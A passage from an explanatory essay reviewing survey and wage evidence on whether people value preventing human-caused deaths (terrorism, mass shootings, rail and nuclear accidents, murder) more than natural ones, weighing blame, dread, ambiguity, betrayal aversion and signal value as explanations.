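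### Whether victims chose the risk

Viscusi thinks people give disaster deaths a low weight because they hold the victims partly responsible. According to Vanderbilt Law School, he thinks public support for victims of natural disasters is tempered by moral hazard, which is when people take more risks because they know someone else will cover their losses. For example, a family may build on an exposed beach because it expects the government to pay for a new house after a storm. Viscusi also mentions that terrorism creates dread and that people cannot control their exposure to it.

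Viscusi and Zeckhauser's questions about government aid allow a rough test of the idea that people blame disaster victims.

| Who would receive government aid | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Victims of natural disasters in general | 82.2% |
| Disaster victims who chose to live in high-risk areas | 37.0% |
| People who rebuild in high-risk parts of New Orleans and suffer another hurricane | 36.1% |
| Families of people killed by international terrorists | 77.1% |

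Support fell by more than half when the question mentioned that victims had chosen to live somewhere dangerous. The question described these places as often "attractive and expensive", which could have put people off helping the rich. But support was just as low for people rebuilding in New Orleans, most of whom were poor, so choice clearly matters to people when someone points it out.

Support for aid to disaster victims in general was slightly higher than support for aid to the families of terrorism victims, which counts against Viscusi's explanation. If people routinely thought of disaster victims as reckless, support for them should have been lower. The policy choices Viscusi gave respondents concerned deaths from natural disasters in general, so for his explanation to hold, respondents would have had to think of beachfront owners without a prompt. The answers about aid suggest that most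 did not.

This comparison is also limited because the disaster questions concerned subsidised insurance and compensation, mainly for property, while the terrorism question concerned lost family income. People can also refuse aid without thinking that the victims' lives matter less. Money for rebuilding on a flood plain encourages people to live in places likely to flood again, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser use the term "efficient compassion" for a willingness to help that takes such incentives into account. Personal interest also affected support for aid. Among people who rated their own disaster risk as above average, 51% supported aid to those who had chosen high-risk areas, compared with 32% of those who rated it as below average.

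A direct test would keep the hazard and the number of deaths the same and vary only whether the victims could have lived elsewhere. If people discount flood deaths because they blame the victims for living in a dangerous place, they should give full weight to the deaths of victims who had no such choice, such as patients in a public hospital.

Katrina could also have affected respondents' answers in the other direction. The hurricane was natural, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser refer to a "governmental failure" to rescue the city's black residents, and respondents may have partly blamed officials for many of the deaths. If people give extra weight to deaths from negligence, thinking of Katrina would have raised the weight they gave to disaster deaths. The gap between terrorism and a disaster that nobody could have handled better might then be larger than the survey found.

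### Beliefs about a risk and preferences about it

A risk belief is a view about the facts, such as how many people terrorists are likely to kill next year. A risk preference is how much someone cares about preventing one kind of death compared with another. Researchers can easily mistake a belief for a preference, because survey respondents may not accept the numbers they are given.

Suppose a survey describes two policies that would each prevent 100 deaths, one from terrorism and one from floods. A respondent thinks that the terrorism policy would really prevent 200, because the next attack could be enormous. She values every death equally and chooses the terrorism policy. The researcher, who assumes that she accepted the stated figures, concludes that she gives terrorism deaths twice the weight. In general:

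measured ratio = ratio of believed to stated effects × ratio of values

This respondent doubles the terrorism figure and accepts the flood figure, so the first term on the right is 2. The second term is 1. If she came to accept both stated figures after getting better information, her apparent premium on terrorism deaths would disappear. Someone who accepted both figures and still preferred the terrorism policy would have a real preference about the cause of death.

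People are prone to this kind of substitution with terrorism because they have little information for estimating the risk. About seven months after the September 11 attacks, Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed Harvard Law School students, whose estimates of the risk varied widely. The students' best guesses were closer to their lowest estimates than to their highest, but they feared very severe worst cases. A respondent who hears "100 deaths" may still have the worst case in mind.

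*Catastrophic Risk*, a later survey by Pike, Shogren and colleagues (2020), raises the same problem. The team, which included Viscusi, asked 321 Americans in 2013 to trade off deaths from a pandemic against deaths from terrorism or an environmental disaster, such as an oil spill or the Fukushima nuclear accident. People valued preventing one terrorism death as much as preventing nearly 1.5 pandemic deaths, and preventing one environmental-disaster death as much as preventing two pandemic deaths. Since most people probably think of pandemics as natural, this looks like another premium on human-caused deaths, similar to Viscusi's. It also suggests that intent doesn't drive the premium, because people gave more weight to deaths from accidents than to deaths from attacks.

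Pike and colleagues thought this result reflected people's beliefs about how likely each kind of death is, rather than a preference about causes. In their view, people value expected deaths equally, but pandemics seemed remote and abstract to Americans in 2013. Part of their evidence is that groups who might feel more exposed to a danger tended to give it more weight. Retired people, for instance, favoured pandemic policies more than others did. Pike and colleagues also suspected that some respondents had confused environmental disasters with natural ones such as Katrina, which would make the comparison between human and natural causes much less clear.

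Beliefs alone don't easily explain the results of their second survey, of 357 people in early 2015. Ebola had killed thousands of people in West Africa and dominated the American news, so a pandemic should have seemed far less abstract, yet the trade-offs hardly changed. Either the news did little to change people's beliefs about their risk, or beliefs were not the main reason people gave pandemic deaths low weight.

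### Mass shootings, terrorism and other murders

Viscusi and Rachel Dalafave examined beliefs more closely in two studies of mass shootings. In the first, published in 2021, people traded off deaths from mass shootings against deaths from international terrorism. Both involve deliberate killing, usually by violent injury, so a person who cares only about human cause or intent should weigh them equally. Respondents consistently gave more weight to preventing the mass-shooting deaths.

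Fear for their own safety doesn't explain why people give mass shootings extra weight. That weight changed little when Dalafave and Viscusi accounted for people's beliefs about their own risk, and even people who thought terrorism threatened them more gave mass shootings more weight. This looks like a real preference, though not one between human and natural causes. People may feel that the government has neglected mass shootings, or they may think of schoolchildren as the typical victims. Knowing that a killing was deliberate isn't enough to predict how much weight people will give it.

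In the second study, from 2023, Dalafave and Viscusi compared people's beliefs about the risks of mass shootings and other gun homicides. They used survey data from before and after two highly publicised mass shootings in 2022, in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas. After the attacks, people overestimated the risk of mass shootings much more, and the odds that they ranked it above the risk of other gun homicides more than doubled. Over a third of respondents thought mass shootings were the greater threat to themselves, and a similar number thought they were the greater threat to the public.

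On average, though, people valued preventing deaths from terrorism and deaths from natural disasters equally. In *Errata*, a correction to the study, Dalafave and Viscusi report the choices people made when the policies would prevent different numbers of deaths.

| Mass-shooting deaths prevented | Other gun homicides prevented | Chose mass shootings | Equally good | Chose other homicides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
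| 20 | 20 | 23% | 53% | 24% |
| 30 | 20 | 55% | 16% | 28% |
| 50 | 20 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 20 | 30 | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| 20 | 50 | 26% | 11% | 63% |

When the numbers were equal, a narrow majority said the policies were equally good, and the rest split almost evenly between them. The average therefore combines people who were indifferent to the kind of shooting with people whose opposite preferences cancelled out.

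Some of the answers can't reflect consistent preferences. Taken literally, the 26% who would prevent 20 mass-shooting deaths instead of 50 other homicides give mass-shooting deaths at least 2.5 times the weight. The 30% who would prevent 20 other homicides instead of 50 mass-shooting deaths give mass-shooting deaths less than half the weight, and the 53% who were indifferent between preventing 20 of each weight them equally. Nobody can consistently hold more than one of these views, yet the shares add up to 109%. Support for the mass-shooting policy also rose only from 55% to 60% when it prevented 30 more deaths than the alternative instead of 10 more. Careless answers and scope insensitivity therefore remain a problem even when people trade lives against lives instead of money.

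People who believed that mass shootings were the greater threat both to themselves and to the public did show a premium. They treated the stated number of mass-shooting deaths as if it were 37.5% higher, so preventing 20 deaths counted as preventing 27.5. Dalafave and Viscusi concluded that dread, the fear attached to hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on people, affects choices about mass shootings mainly by distorting people's beliefs about the risk. If they are right, correcting those beliefs should remove most of the premium.

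The causation could also run the other way. Someone may call mass shootings a greater threat because they especially horrify her, and she would then still give them more weight after learning the true figures. Researchers could test this by giving accurate statistics to a random half of respondents and comparing the two halves' choices.

Viscusi's terrorism survey is open to the same doubt. He asked people how their own risk compared with the average, so we can't tell from their answers how many deaths they thought a terrorism policy would prevent. If respondents had inflated the terrorism figures by 37.5% and accepted the disaster figures, a measured ratio of 1.9 would mean that they valued preventing a terrorism death only about 1.4 times as much as preventing a disaster death. The 37.5% comes from a worried minority thinking about a different danger, so this is only an illustration. But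 it shows that a fairly modest factual error could produce more than half of the extra weight on terrorism deaths.

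## Do industrial and technological accidents carry a premium as well?

In surveys, people often value preventing deaths from train crashes, air accidents and nuclear disasters more highly than preventing deaths from everyday hazards, but usually by less than a factor of two. A few surveys have produced ratios as high as 60, mostly because of how people handle small probabilities. None of these ratios can show that people care more about human-caused deaths than natural ones, because nearly all of the studies compare one human-caused hazard with another, such as train crashes with car crashes.

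Robinson and colleagues list the main results for transport, fire, power generation and pollution. A ratio of 2 means people valued preventing a death from the first hazard twice as much as preventing one from the second.

| Country and year | Responses | Comparison | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, 1995 | 225 | Rail against road | 1.5 |
| UK, 2002 | 254 | Rail and fires against road | 1.2 at most |
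| Sweden, 2004 | 996 | Air travel against taxi travel | 2 |
| Taiwan, 2004 | 1,248 | Air pollution against drinking-water pollution | 2 |
| UK, 2006 | 145 | Murder, drowning, hazardous factories, car crashes, home accidents and home fires against pedestrian accidents | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| UK, 2006 | 145 | Fires in public places against pedestrian accidents | 5.8 |
| UK, 2006 | 145 | Rail against pedestrian accidents | 8.7 |
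| Japan, 2006 | 1,513 | Nuclear disasters against routine deaths from fossil-fuel power | 60 |

Robinson and colleagues distrusted the three largest ratios. Without them, the highest ratios are around 2, and even those may partly reflect people's beliefs about the risks. In the Swedish study, for example, some people seemed to answer based on how dangerous they thought flying was rather than the risk given in the survey.

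### British trains before and after a crash

The British rail results are the most instructive because researchers measured them several times. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a report for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, gives the figures behind the 2002 entry in the table. In late 1998, people gave preventing a rail death 0.83 times the weight of preventing a road death. On the same scale, the weight was 0.92 for deaths from fires in public places and 0.93 for deaths from fires at home.

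In October 1999, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. When the researchers repeated the survey a few months later, the weight on rail deaths had risen to 1.00, so even after a notorious disaster, respondents weighted rail deaths only as heavily as road deaths. The weights on the two kinds of fire had hardly changed. Some of the rise in the rail weight may reflect self-interest, because the second survey deliberately included more regular train passengers.

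The "1.2 at most" in the table therefore seems to reverse the rail result. Dividing 1 by 0.834, the unrounded figure for 1998, gives 1.2, which is the extra weight people gave to *road* deaths.

If people weigh rail and road deaths about equally, how did the 2006 study produce a ratio of 8.7 for rail?

### How people handled small risks

The 2006 figure measures something narrower than the value of preventing a death. Chilton and colleagues wanted to separate people's dread of a hazard from their reaction to how common it is. They first asked people to compare two accidents without naming them. Their report on the project describes 78 participants.

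Suppose accident A kills 400 people a year in a population of 50 million, and accident B kills 10. A participant has to accept an extra risk of 10 in 50 million from one of them. If she picks B, the researchers keep raising the extra risk from B until she would rather accept the extra 10 in 50 million from A. She knows nothing about either accident except how common it is, so she should switch almost as soon as the extra risk from B exceeds 10 in 50 million. Otherwise, she would be accepting a higher total chance of dying for no reason.

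Most participants did something else. They chose to increase the smaller risk and let it grow until the two risks looked similar. Someone who follows this rule all the way accepts an extra 400 from B to avoid an extra 10 from A:

ratio = 400 ÷ 10 = 40

She appears to think that dying in accident A is 40 times as bad as dying in accident B, although she doesn't know what either accident is. Of the 71 people whose reasoning the researchers classified, 53 used some version of this rule and only 5 answered as standard theory predicts. The other 13 looked at percentage increases, which pushes the ratio in the opposite direction.

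The researchers then named the accidents and asked again. Dividing the second ratio by the first removes the effect of these rules and leaves the effect of the name, which they called dread. The 8.7 for rail was calculated this way. It doesn't mean people would accept 8.7 pedestrian deaths to prevent one rail death, because in a real choice they would also react to how rare rail deaths are. Chilton and colleagues think the two reactions roughly cancel out, which would explain why rail and road deaths received similar weights. They supported this with a statistical model that fitted the data well, but it had only five data points.

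The dread ratios are also unstable. A participant whose ratio was 0.025 before she knew the causes and 1 afterwards has a dread ratio of 40, and a few such people can dominate an average. With one averaging method, removing a single extreme answer reduced the dread ratio for car accidents from 2,036 to 1.03. The dread ratio for rail ranged from about 0.5 to almost 19, depending on the method and on how many extreme answers the researchers removed.

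Murder is the most relevant hazard in the study because it is the only intentional one. Its rank also depends on how the answers are averaged. In the table it scores no more than 1.9, far below rail, but under the method that Chilton and colleagues considered least vulnerable to odd answers, it was the most dreaded hazard. We can't tell from the study whether people dread deliberate killing more than accidents.

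Follow-up interviews with 13 participants also revealed that one man had treated the risk of murder as somebody else's, although the researchers had asked him to treat it as his own. He was willing to let that risk rise by 1,500 in 50 million. He explained that he drove about 10,000 miles a year, whereas murder mostly happened to people who mixed "in the wrong circles". His answer makes murder look unimportant to him, but he may have thought it wouldn't happen to him.

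### Why nuclear accidents came out 60 times worse

In the Japanese survey, people chose between ways of reducing deaths from electricity generation. Each nuclear power option specified the probability of a disaster and the number of deaths if one occurred. Itaoka, Saito and colleagues (2006) found in *The Effect of Risk Characteristics on the Willingness to Pay* that respondents focused on the number of deaths rather than the probability.

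Some invented numbers show how this inflates the ratio. Suppose a woman would pay $6 to prevent 10 routine deaths a year from burning coal, or $0.60 per death. A nuclear accident that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so eliminating that risk would prevent one expected death a year. She pictures the 1,000 deaths and offers $36. That is $36 per expected death, 60 times what she would pay per death from coal.

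If the survey had given the accident a 1 in 100 chance, preventing it would avert 10 expected deaths a year. She would still picture 1,000 deaths and offer $36, so the ratio would fall to 6. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would rise to 600. The ratio depends on the probability the researchers chose, so it isn't a stable measure of how bad she thinks a nuclear death is.

People can reasonably think that a single disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate deaths, perhaps because it destroys a whole community. But the less likely the disaster is, the less they should pay to prevent it. The 1995 British study found little sign that people give extra weight to deaths in large accidents.

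Fear of nuclear technology doesn't seem to explain the result either. Itaoka and colleagues found that the word "nuclear" had no effect on willingness to pay (WTP), while the phrase "fossil-fueled power generation" reduced it. If people were reacting to a rare event with a huge death toll, they might react the same way to an asteroid or a volcanic eruption.

### Blame for accidents

Blame could explain why people want to prevent some accidents more than others, but researchers have used the word in different senses that are easy to confuse. In *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs*, Subramanian and Cropper (2000) used it to mean how far people were to blame for their own exposure to a risk, as smokers arguably are. They did not ask whether companies or criminals were to blame.

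They interviewed 1,013 Americans by telephone in late 1993. Respondents chose between an environmental programme, such as controlling industrial air pollution, and a public health programme, such as vaccinating against pneumonia. They first chose between programmes that would save the same number of lives, then chose again with the rejected programme saving more. Respondents also rated the programmes and the risks on 10-point scales.

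Combining the choices with the ratings shows how much each feature mattered in terms of lives saved. Rating one risk 10% more serious than another counted for about as much as saving 15% more lives. A 10% difference in blame counted for about as much as saving 0.5% more lives, and the data were consistent with blame having no effect. Subramanian and Cropper suggested that people may hold victims responsible without letting that affect their view of whether the government should protect them.

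British respondents did let blame affect their choices. In another part of the research that Chilton and colleagues report, people chose which deaths to prevent, given the number and age of the victims, how long they would suffer and who was most to blame. They gave preventing rail deaths clear priority over preventing the deaths of car users. But the survey described the rail passengers as blameless and the car drivers as mainly responsible for their own deaths. When the researchers used their model to remove this difference in blame, the ratio of the weight given to rail deaths to that given to car deaths fell to 1.16. Much of the apparent premium on rail deaths therefore arose because respondents gave less weight to the deaths of drivers who were to blame.

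Respondents rated blame themselves in the American survey, while in the British one they were told who was responsible, which may explain the different results. Neither survey isolates the effect of a third party's wrongdoing, and someone who doesn't care whether a victim was careless can still be outraged that a company cut corners.

In the American data, the typical respondent never needed one programme to save more than 2.5 times as many lives as the other to find them equally attractive. But in three of the six comparisons, between 21% and 30% of respondents chose the environmental programme even when the other would save 100 times as many lives. Including these people could make the average ratio enormous, so a large average may be a poor guide to what most people would accept.

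### Risks that nobody can estimate

A risk is ambiguous when nobody can reliably estimate its probability, for example because experts disagree. New technologies often create such risks, and so do terrorists, who change their plans in response to security measures. If people dislike ambiguity, they may pay more to reduce these risks than unambiguous ones, even when the best estimate of the number of deaths is the same.

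Three of the studies that Robinson and colleagues collected tested whether people value reducing a risk more when its size is ambiguous. In North Carolina, 646 people gave slightly more weight to a risk when two estimates of it were further apart. In a study of food poisoning, ambiguity raised willingness to pay by a factor of 1.3 to 2, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. In the third study, doubling the ambiguity about the risks of transporting nuclear waste raised the compensation Nevadans said they would want by about 75%. Robinson and colleagues concluded that ambiguity could at most double the value of reducing a risk.

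But some natural risks are more ambiguous than human-caused ones. Nobody can say how many people a new virus will kill, whereas the number of road deaths barely changes from year to year. A preference for reducing ambiguous risks would therefore favour preventing a pandemic over preventing car crashes. This preference could also affect spending less than these results suggest. The 1995 rail study suggested that people might dislike the ambiguity of rare catastrophes but also doubt that any programme could prevent them.

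### Cancer and dread

Economists have studied cancer more than any other dreaded cause of death. People often link it to pesticides, radiation and factory chemicals, so a premium on preventing cancer deaths could be mistaken for a premium on preventing industrial harm.

Results for cancer vary widely. One American study found that people were indifferent between preventing deaths from lymphoma and preventing car deaths, while another found that people valued preventing cancer deaths up to three times as highly. Much of the disagreement may come from timing. Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, point out that cancer may appear many years after exposure, and that people care less about deaths far in the future. They cite a study of 157 people in which the extra weight on cancer came mainly from the illness before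 death. This extra weight disappeared when the cancer would take 10 years to develop, and became a discount at 25 years.

Olofsson and colleagues, with funding from the drug company Janssen, asked 500 Swedes aged 50 to 74 what they would pay to reduce their own risk of dying from five causes: two cancers, road accidents, sudden cardiac arrest and ALS, a fatal nerve disease. People valued reducing their risk of dying from cancer 26% to 76% more than reducing their risk of dying in a road accident, but no more than reducing their risk of dying from cardiac arrest or ALS. This suggests that "cancer premium" is a misleading name, because road deaths may be an unusually low benchmark.

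The Swedes also paid about 17% more when they could eliminate a risk entirely. This could add to a premium for preventing deaths from technological hazards, because a country can close its nuclear plants but can't prevent earthquakes.

Who provides the protection may matter as much as dread. In *Does the Cause of Death Matter?*, Alberini and Ščasný (2010) surveyed residents of Milan about cancer, respiratory illness and road accidents. The value of a statistical life (VSL) was €2 million higher at the highest level of dread than at the lowest, and also €2 million higher when a public programme reduced the risk instead of a private measure. The word "cancer" added almost €1 million beyond what dread and the other factors predicted.

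Industrial and natural hazards are hard to compare because they often have different remedies. Governments usually regulate a polluting factory, whereas people often see their own doctor about a natural illness. If a survey describes each hazard with its usual remedy, a preference for public programmes will look like a premium on preventing industrial deaths.

### Pay for the risk of being murdered

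Wage data can be used to check these surveys, at least on the difference between deliberate and accidental deaths. Scotton and Taylor (2011), in *Valuing risk reductions*, used records of more than 37,000 deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 1997, about a fifth of them from violence. They calculated separate risks of homicide, transport accidents and other accidents for each combination of occupation and industry, and matched these to the pay of 43,261 workers.

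If workers care only about the chance of dying, the same increase in risk should have the same effect on pay whatever the cause. In most versions of their model, Scotton and Taylor could reject equal effects for homicide and accidents, but they mostly could not for transport accidents and other accidents. Employers and workers therefore seem to treat the risk of homicide differently from the risk of a fatal accident.

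However, a difference in pay isn't necessarily a premium. Many of the jobs with the highest risk of homicide, such as driving a taxi or working as a cashier, pay badly for reasons unrelated to that risk. To limit this problem, Scotton and Taylor studied only people who earned at least $630 a week, which excluded many of the workers most likely to be killed. They also acknowledge that some of their estimates are fragile.

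### The few comparisons with natural causes

Some of these studies do set a human cause against a natural one, mostly by chance, and the results conflict.

In two comparisons in Subramanian and Cropper's survey, most respondents preferred controlling a human-caused hazard to controlling a natural one, but this could reflect their other beliefs about the hazards and programmes rather than a premium on preventing human-caused deaths. When both programmes would save the same number of lives, 72% preferred banning a pesticide on fruit to controlling radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground, and 63% preferred controlling industrial air pollution to vaccinating people against pneumonia. But people also rated pesticides as a more serious danger than radon, especially to themselves, and over half of those who chose to control air pollution mentioned other benefits, such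 as cleaner air.

Chilton and colleagues' British study of dread suggests the opposite. They counted drowning, which often involves no one else, among the clearly dreaded hazards. The least dreaded was being hit by a vehicle as a pedestrian, where another person is nearly always involved and often at fault.

The Swedish results are also evidence against a general premium. Of the five causes of death, people valued preventing road deaths, which are human-caused, the least. They placed a higher value on preventing deaths from sudden cardiac arrest, which is usually natural. Both can kill quickly, so a long illness doesn't explain the difference.

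Viscusi's terrorism survey left open whether his respondents gave a low weight to all natural deaths or only to deaths from natural disasters. The Swedes valued preventing cardiac arrest more than preventing road deaths, which favours the view that the low weight was specific to disasters. The comparison is rough, because Viscusi asked Americans about public policy while the Swedes were paying for their own safety, and people in their sixties may worry more about their hearts than about car crashes.

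## Why do people react differently to human-caused and natural hazards?

People probably react differently for several reasons at once, which would help explain why the premium is large in some comparisons and missing in others. Blame is the best-supported explanation, but it can work in either direction. People are keener to prevent a harm when they are angry at a culprit, but less willing to help afterwards when they suspect the victims share the blame. Dread helps explain why people fear a nuclear accident more than a car crash, but not why they would care who caused an otherwise identical flood.

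### Five explanations and what they predict

An earthquake and a chemical leak that each kill ten people differ in much more than their cause. The leak may make people angry, frighten them more or convince them that other factories are unsafe. Any of these reactions could lead people to place a premium on preventing human-caused deaths, but each would do so under different conditions.

| Explanation | What people react to | When a premium should appear |
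| --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | Somebody did wrong | When there is a culprit, but not after an accident that nobody could have prevented |
| Dread | The hazard seems uncontrollable and catastrophic | For terrifying natural hazards as well as human-caused ones |
| Preference for the natural | The source of the harm is human or artificial | Even when nobody is at fault |
| Betrayal | The harm comes from someone or something meant to protect people | When a safety inspector is at fault more than when a stranger is |
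| Signal | The event suggests that more harm is coming | Only while people expect more future harm from the human cause |

Suppose a levee gives way in a storm, 20 people drown, and an inquiry finds that the builder used cheap materials. People may be furious with the builder, feel betrayed because the levee was there to protect them, and worry about the firm's other levees. If they offer to pay more to prevent a flood like this than a natural one, we can't tell from the amount alone which reaction led them to do so.

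### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate long lists of hazards on several scales. The scales covered whether people choose to face the hazard, whether they can control it, how many people it could kill at once, how new it is and how well scientists understand it. This became known as the psychometric approach to risk.

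The ratings overlapped heavily. If people saw a hazard as uncontrollable, for example, they usually saw it as catastrophic too. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many overlapping ratings to a few dimensions, and found two main ones. "Dread" combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown" described hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. On Slovic's 1987 map of hazards, nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

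Engineers and safety analysts usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) objected that this definition treats a small chance of a huge disaster and a large chance of a minor one as equal whenever the expected harm is the same. They argued that most people have a much broader idea of risk.

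Slovic's map can't explain a premium on preventing human-caused deaths, though, because it didn't include earthquakes or floods. It covered technologies, substances and activities, such as pesticides, handguns and skiing, so it shows only why people fear some human-made hazards more than others. The definition of dread doesn't favour human causes either. A major earthquake can kill thousands of people who could do nothing to stop it, so dread should make people pay more to prevent earthquake deaths than deaths from faulty gas heaters.

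The lightning experiment's results are also hard to explain by dread, because participants tended to prefer lightning to the power line even though they found lightning scarier.

Dread matters more as a confounder in comparisons such as terrorism with floods. Even its effect on how much people will pay to reduce a hazard is less certain than the psychometric map suggests. Psychometric studies mostly show that hazards with higher average dread ratings also have higher average risk ratings. They don't show that making someone dread a hazard more would make her pay more to reduce it.

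### The same number of dead birds

Researchers can rule out some of these differences by keeping the harm the same and changing only its cause. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, did this in four experiments. For example, participants who learned how many birds an oil spill had killed judged the same loss more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Since the number of birds was the same, participants could not simply have imagined a larger loss, as the museum visitors may have done with the dolphins.

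Siegrist and Sütterlin attributed the result to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by the quick good or bad feeling it gives them. Participants' feelings "fully mediated" their judgements, meaning that the hazard's cause had no additional effect once the analysis accounted for how bad people felt.

But someone may feel bad about an oil spill because she blames a careless company, dislikes artificial things or expects another spill. The data would show a bad feeling and a harsh judgement in each case. The affect heuristic therefore describes how a reaction affects people's judgements, and is compatible with most of the other explanations. Siegrist and Sütterlin also call the result a bias, which is right only if the number of birds is all that matters.

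In the same research, people judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. Both technologies are human-made, so human cause itself can't explain the difference, though people may see solar power as closer to nature.

### Harm by humans or harm by us

Some people seem to object to human causes in general. In *Thinking About Global Warming* (2006), Baron quotes an American who didn't mind natural extinctions but disliked those caused by people: "If it's going to happen, it should happen naturally." Baron calls this attitude naturalism, but he suspected that it might really be a sense of responsibility to repair damage one's own group has done.

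To separate the two, Baron asked 76 people to imagine living in a rich country. In the scenario, global warming would shrink some countries' economies by 10% in 50 years, and rich countries could reduce the loss to 2% by making a sacrifice now. Participants said how large that sacrifice should be, as a percentage of the rich countries' economies. Baron varied who had caused the warming and who would suffer from it.

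| Cause of the warming | Poor countries suffer | Rich countries suffer, but not the participant's own | Rich countries suffer, including the participant's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nature | 4.51% | 4.21% | 5.74% |
| Poor countries | 4.14% | 4.32% | 5.12% |
| Rich countries, but not the participant's own | 4.53% | 4.16% | 5.11% |
| Rich countries, including the participant's own | 5.61% | 5.29% | 6.26% |

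When warming would harm poor countries, participants supported almost the same sacrifice whether nature or other rich countries had caused it. They supported about a quarter more when their own country had helped cause it. In the full analysis, Baron also found no general effect of human causation. Participants were willing to pay less when poor countries had caused the warming than when nature had.

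These answers suggest that people pay to address harm because they see it as caused by "us", not just because humans caused it. The Dutch seal study found the opposite, however. People were willing to pay more to address a threat from drilling companies than one from climate change, to which nearly everyone contributes.

The two studies may have measured different things. Baron asked what rich countries should sacrifice, which invites people to think about fairness between nations. The Dutch economists asked what respondents' own households would pay to stop a particular threat, and it is much easier to get angry at an oil company than at "some rich countries". Baron's sample was also small, and he asked about economic losses instead of deaths. His results weaken the case that people generally prefer natural harms to human-caused ones, but they don't show that people are indifferent to others'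 wrongdoing.

Baron also points out that people can usually control human-caused harm more easily than natural harm. Preferring to tackle human causes could therefore be a sensible rule of thumb for where money will do the most good, and people may apply it even when a survey tells them that both remedies work equally well.

### When protection does the harm

People especially dislike harm from something they trusted to keep them safe. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff named this reaction betrayal aversion in 2003. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes their main experiment, in which people chose between two cars that were identical except for their airbags. In a serious accident, the driver of car A had a 2% chance of dying. The driver of car B had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the force of the airbag in an accident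 they would otherwise have survived.

In 10,000 serious accidents, there would be 200 deaths with car A and 101 with car B, including one caused by the airbag. In another study with this kind of choice, which Koehler and Gershoff published later, most participants avoided the safer car, according to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*.

We can work out how bad a death from the airbag would have to be to justify that choice. Give an ordinary death in the crash a weight of 1 and a death from the airbag a weight of *w*. Per 10,000 accidents:

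harm with car A = 200

harm with car B = 100 + *w*

Car A is better only if *w* is more than 100. Hardly anyone can believe that dying from an airbag is 100 times as bad as dying from the crash itself. More likely, people rejected the airbag because it could kill them and gave little thought to how rarely it would. The same neglect of probability produced the enormous ratio for nuclear accidents in Japan.

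The later study, *Safety First* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011), supports this reading. More people chose the safer product when they saw the risks in visual form, saw positive images or chose for someone else. Betrayal aversion also shrank when the product caused harm by omission rather than action. Koehler and Gershoff concluded that emotion drives the effect, although they had earlier defended betrayal aversion against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005). Some dislike of betrayal may well be reasonable. But a choice that people abandon after seeing a picture of the odds is weaker evidence that they think avoiding betrayal is worth doubling their risk of death.

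An airbag has no intentions, so it can betray someone only in a loose sense. When a person is to blame, the strength of the reaction depends on what that person owed to others. Aimone and colleagues report that Koehler and Gershoff's participants saw treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor.

Economists have studied betrayal with games that risk money rather than lives. In an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, described by Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), people could keep $10 or take a risk that would leave them with either $15 or $8. On average, they wanted at least a 37% chance of getting the $15 when a lottery decided the outcome, but 54% when it depended on whether another person proved trustworthy. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found that people in six countries were generally less willing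 to take a risk on a person than on chance. However, Fetchenhauer and Dunning note that another follow-up only partly replicated the original result.

Aimone and colleagues had each of their 56 students play both kinds of game to see how individuals differed. About 45% demanded better odds from a person than from chance, 23% demanded the same odds, and 32% demanded better odds from chance than from a person. The average gap was only about 4 percentage points, compared with 17 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment. If attitudes to deadly risks vary as much, a modest average premium on preventing human-caused deaths could hide a large group of people who feel the opposite.

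Betrayal can also affect decisions about health. In March 2021, researchers gave 888 Americans hypothetical choices about vaccines. More than a third were averse to betrayal, which reduced vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022).

Betrayal can explain the premium for only some human-caused deaths. A foreign terrorist has no special duty to protect his victims and has not won their trust, so betrayal would not explain a premium on preventing the deaths he causes, unless people blame their own government for failing to stop him. It would explain a premium much better when the deaths are caused by a corrupt safety inspector or a negligent hospital. The experiments about seals and dolphins didn't vary whether the culprit had a duty to protect the animals, so they can't show how much betrayal adds to ordinary blame.

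### An accident as a warning

Kasperson and colleagues observe that a train crash can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains and know that they sometimes crash. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic-engineering laboratory may alarm a whole country, because people take it as evidence that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse accidents will follow. Researchers call this the event's signal value.

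Reacting this way can be rational. Suppose people are 90% sure that a new type of reactor will have an accident about once in 1,000 years, but think there is a 10% chance that it will have one every 10 years. Their overall estimate of the yearly risk is about 1.1%. If an accident happens in the first year, they should become about 92% sure that the reactor is the dangerous kind, and their estimate should rise to about 9%, roughly eight times what it was, even if the accident killed nobody. One more car crash would hardly change anyone's estimate, because the accident rate for cars is already well known.

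A premium based on signal value comes from a belief about future harm, as does the premium among people who overestimated the threat from mass shootings. Natural events can also signal future harm, so the first few deaths from an unfamiliar virus may matter far more to the public than the same number from seasonal flu.

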